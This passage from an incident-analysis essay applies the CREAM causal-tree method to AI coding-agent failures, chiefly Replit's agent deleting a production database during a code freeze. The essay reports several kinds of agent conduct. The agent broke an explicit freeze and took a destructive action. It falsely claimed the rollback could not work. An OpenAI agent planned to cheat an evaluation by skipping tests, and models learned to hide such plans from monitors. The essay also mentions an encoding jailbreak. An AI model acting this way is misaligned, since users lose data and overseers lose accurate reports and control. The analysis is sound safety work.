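According to Tom's Hardware's *AI coding platform goes rogue during code freeze* (2025), the agent reported the loss of data on 1,206 executives and at least 1,196 companies, and told Lemkin that he could not restore it. The Register's *Vibe coding service Replit deleted user's production database* (2025) quotes his 19 July post, in which he reported that the rollback had worked after all. The agent broke another code freeze the next day.

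The damage was therefore smaller than it first appeared. heise online's *Artificial intelligence* reports that the data were real but the app was a demonstration, and that Lemkin lost about 100 hours of work.

#### With labels

The MIT labels are brief but reasonable: lack of capability or robustness, AI, unintentional, after deployment. None of them covers the false claim about the rollback. The OECD's *Replit AI Coding Tool Deletes Live Production Database and Fakes Data* (2025) adds economic and reputational harm, the same harm labels the OECD gives PocketOS. The Replit entry's AI-generated explanation cites "permanent data loss", although Lemkin got the data back.

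The OECD's labels can also be wrong, and a reader would notice only by checking the story. The OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026) lists real estate as an affected industry, but PocketOS's customers rent out cars. The summary calls PocketOS a "rental management platform", which may explain the mistake.

#### With a causal tree

"Timing, too early" fits the agent's error better than "wrong object". The agent damaged live data during development, but Replit's system had only one database, so there was no separate test database that the agent should have used instead. Lemkin's rule would have allowed a change after he had approved it, so the error is changing the live data before getting permission. That definition is broad enough to include the reasons the agent could reach those data. The false statement about the rollback is a second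 error mode and needs its own tree.

SaaStr's *Replit’s New Release Address Most of the Challenges We Hit Vibe Coding* gives the customer's account of both failures. Amjad Masad, Replit's chief executive, responded within days. He called the incident "unacceptable" and announced the automatic separation of development and production databases, according to The Stack's *Vibe coding CEO deletes production database*.

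| Consequent | Antecedent | Evidence | Link |
|---|---|---|---|
| Timing, too early | Wrong assumption: the command was safe | The agent's later message | Inferred |
| Wrong assumption | Misleading tool result: "No changes detected" | The same message, without a tool log | Unknown |
| Timing, too early | Priority error: dealing with the empty database came before the freeze | The agent's later message | Inferred |
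| Timing, too early | Unenforced limit: the freeze was only an instruction | Lemkin's account; the breach on 20 July | Evidenced |
| Unenforced limit | Poor design or setup | Replit offered no way to enforce a freeze | Evidenced |
| Timing, too early | Excessive access: the agent could change live data | SaaStr's account | Evidenced |
| Excessive access | Poor design or setup: one shared database | SaaStr's account; Replit's repair | Evidenced |
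| Poor design or setup | Known risk left open | An apparently earlier announcement by Replit | Inferred |
| Poor design or setup | Inadequate testing | None published | Unknown |
| Statement, contradicts the record | Wrong assumption: no copy could be restored | The rollback worked | Inferred |
| Wrong assumption | Missing information: no access to Replit's documentation | SaaStr's account; Replit's repair | Inferred |
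| Missing information | Poor design or setup | Replit later gave the agent access | Evidenced |

The unknown links are questions for an investigator. A strict CREAM analysis would leave them out.

All five links supported by evidence lead to the tools or the organisation, and all three links from an error mode to the model are inferences. The customer and the company agree on how Replit had set up the database, but almost all the evidence about why the agent acted comes from text it produced afterwards. The agent mentioned the freeze in that text, but this does not show that the freeze influenced its earlier action. The agent may have overlooked the instruction or given it too little weight.

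The possible organisational cause comes from two summaries of Replit's announcements. Plushcap's *Safe Vibe Coding* lists database separation among the features Replit was introducing. Neon, the company whose technology stored the project's history, links to the same Replit post in an article that seems to predate the incident. If the order is right, Replit knew that sharing a database was risky but had not yet protected Lemkin's app. The summaries don't explain the delay. Neon's article also describes restoring earlier versions of an app's data as well as its code, so the agent may have denied the existence of a feature Replit had recently advertised.

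#### What emptied the database

The whole first tree depends on the assumption that the agent's command deleted the data, but the agent's messages make this uncertain. The agent wrote that it ran the command because the database already appeared empty. If the database was empty, something else had removed the data. If the queries returned nothing for another reason, such as a mistake in the queries, the command could have deleted data that were still there.

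"No changes detected" adds to the puzzle, because a command with nothing to change should not have destroyed anything. *How to Prevent an AI Agent From Dropping Your Production Database* (Tianzhou, 2026), a database company's blog post, says the command dropped every table, but also points out that Lemkin's evidence was a chat transcript. A server log with the time of each command would probably show whether this command dropped the tables. Investigators could also run it on a restored copy of the database.

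Replit's main repair, a separate production database, would have protected the data from whichever development command removed it. Replit's *Development and production* confirms that a published app now has its own production database. Similarly, engineers can remove the danger posed by the subway's short signal blocks without knowing exactly why the operator failed to stop.

#### What the tree adds

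That repair could be found without the tree. SaaStr listed five problems without a linked scheme: the shared database, the broken freeze, the agent's false claims, its lack of documentation, and the absence of a planning-only mode. Replit began to address them within 72 hours. This is a good result for a flat list, although its author knew the case first-hand and explained each item.

The tree does show which repair addresses which failure. Access to documentation might prevent another false claim about rollbacks, but it would not protect the data. A planning mode lets the user discuss ideas safely, but SaaStr notes that it does not enforce a freeze once the agent is working again. Following the branch from the shared database also raises the question of why Replit had not separated the databases sooner, which SaaStr's list leaves out.

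Some of the tree's structure comes from the scheme rather than the evidence. The tree traces the false statement about the rollback to a wrong assumption partly because the scheme has no entry for deliberate deception. If the trace showed that the agent had read about the rollback feature before denying that it existed, the missing documentation would no longer explain the statement.

Applying the scheme also showed that none of its twelve causes covers a user's misunderstanding. SaaStr, for example, asks whether it was at fault for not realising that testing and live use shared a database. CREAM has "insufficient knowledge" for this. *Cuando la IA borra tu base de datos* reproduces a news report that presents such misunderstandings as the main lesson of the incident. Adding "insufficient knowledge" as an antecedent of "poor design or setup" would let analysts reach it, but they would also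 have to judge how much Replit should have expected a customer without technical training to know.

### Objections to transferring CREAM

CREAM's categories may not describe a language model at all. Larouzee and colleagues attribute the method's strength to its basis in the cognitive and behavioural sciences, which concern people. In the Replit transcript, the agent wrote that it had panicked. CREAM lists fear and psychological stress among its causes, so an analyst could easily take that statement as evidence for one of them, but it is not an observation of the model's state.

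Defining the categories by behaviour avoids part of this problem. In the illustrative scheme, an agent "overlooks information" if it acts as though information in its input were absent. An investigator can test this by moving the information to a more prominent place and rerunning the step. Ezell and colleagues similarly treat cognitive errors as a way to form hypotheses. Their example is a model that refuses a harmful request in plain text but complies when someone encodes it. Calling this a failure of understanding makes it reasonable to test the request in other disguises and other languages. If no test can separate overlooking information from misinterpreting it, the scheme should merge the two categories.

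The lack of research behind the links is a more serious weakness. DREAM's developers supported theirs with a literature review, while the fifteen links above are guesses informed by a few incidents. A bad list could do harm, as it did when CREAM's links kept fatigue out of the tree for one ship that had run aground. Unlike ship accidents, agent failures can be rerun to test many of the links, though not those within an organisation. For example, if correcting misleading tool results rarely changes what agents do, the link from those results to wrong assumptions should be removed. Until such tests exist, analysts should be free to record unlisted links, marked as such.

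A weakness common in one model may also disappear from its successor before anyone has collected enough cases to study it, and Ezell and colleagues expect the most common factors to shift over time. Causes outside the model seem to last longer. Excessive access contributed to both the Replit and PocketOS deletions, which happened nine months apart with different agents. In another case, described in the OECD's *AI Coding Assistant Accidentally Deletes 2.5 Years of Website Data* (2026), Claude Code deleted a website's live systems and backups during a server migration. Tianzhou calls the accidental deletion of a production database "the oldest story in the book", because people did it long before agents. A scheme could therefore keep its entries for tools and organisations fairly stable and record the model's version with every entry for the model.

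Deliberate rule-breaking is harder to classify. None of CREAM's 49 general causes is a violation, and an agent that games its goal has not made a slip. Ezell and colleagues cite an OpenAI agent whose written reasoning contained a plan to cheat an evaluation by skipping tests. The error mode is easy to code ("timing, omitted"), but it would be the same if the agent had forgotten the tests. A reminder might help a forgetful agent, whereas an agent that has learned to pass evaluations by any available means needs different training. The illustrative scheme would record a priority error caused by unsuitable training, which is probably adequate where the evidence is clear. However, that evidence can disappear, because the research that Ezell and colleagues cite found that penalising models for writing about such plans could teach them to hide the plans while continuing to cheat.

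Finally, several agents can cause harm together when none of them has made a mistake. Suppose one agent pauses a shop's advertising whenever stock is low, and another orders less stock whenever sales fall. A brief shortage stops the advertising, sales fall, and the second agent cuts the next order, which makes the shortage worse. Both agents follow their instructions, so an analyst has no wrong action to start from. DREAM's separate tree for each driver would not help, because the problem is the loop between the agents. Hollnagel abandoned CREAM because of this kind of failure, and FRAM or CAST would suit it better.

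The PocketOS case is a milder example. Tom's Hardware's *Claude-powered AI coding agent deletes entire company database in 9 seconds* reports that the hosting company's interface erased the backups after the agent had deleted the main database. A tree can include this if the analyst defines the error as the loss of both, but a CAST diagram would show more clearly that nothing prevented one mistaken command from deleting every copy of the data.

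### Agreement, cost, evidence and repairs

| | Flat labels | Linked scheme |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement | High in some tests, moderate in others | Unmeasured for agents; unmeasured for links in DREAM |
| Cost | Minutes or less with a language model | Hours or days of an analyst's time |
| Evidence needed | A news report is enough for labels of harm | Traces, tool logs, access settings and company records |
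| Choosing repairs | Shows which problems are common | Can show where to break a particular chain |

Analysts will probably still agree more often on labels than on trees, even though results for MAST's categories varied between teams. A tree requires several judgements in a row, and disagreements accumulate. If two analysts agree on each link 80% of the time, and their disagreements are independent, they will agree on every link of a four-link branch only 41% of the time (0.8⁴). Analysts who disagree about a link may still choose the same repair. For example, two people who disagreed about why Replit's agent ran its command could both recommend separate databases.

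Building a tree for every incident would take too long. At three days per tree, one analyst would need about twenty years to cover the 1,600 incidents that the MIT team's language model has labelled. A language model might be able to draft trees too, but this is still untested.

Missing evidence limits trees just as much. The Replit case had unusually good public evidence, because the customer published the agent's messages and the company explained its repairs, yet seven of the twelve links are still inferred or unknown. For a typical incident with one short news story, nearly all the links would be inferred or unknown. A company investigating its own agent could settle more of them.

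A linked scheme is more useful for choosing repairs when accidents with the same label often have different causal chains. Suppose a company has 100 accidental deletions, all labelled "lack of capability or robustness". If 90 of them involved a shared database, a few investigations would probably reveal the main repair, and trees for the rest would add little. If the deletions divide evenly among shared databases, broad keys, unchecked errors and missing backups, no single repair would deal with most of them, and the company would need to distinguish the chains. It could do this by building trees for a random sample. It could also turn the common chains into more specific labels and use those to sort later cases quickly.
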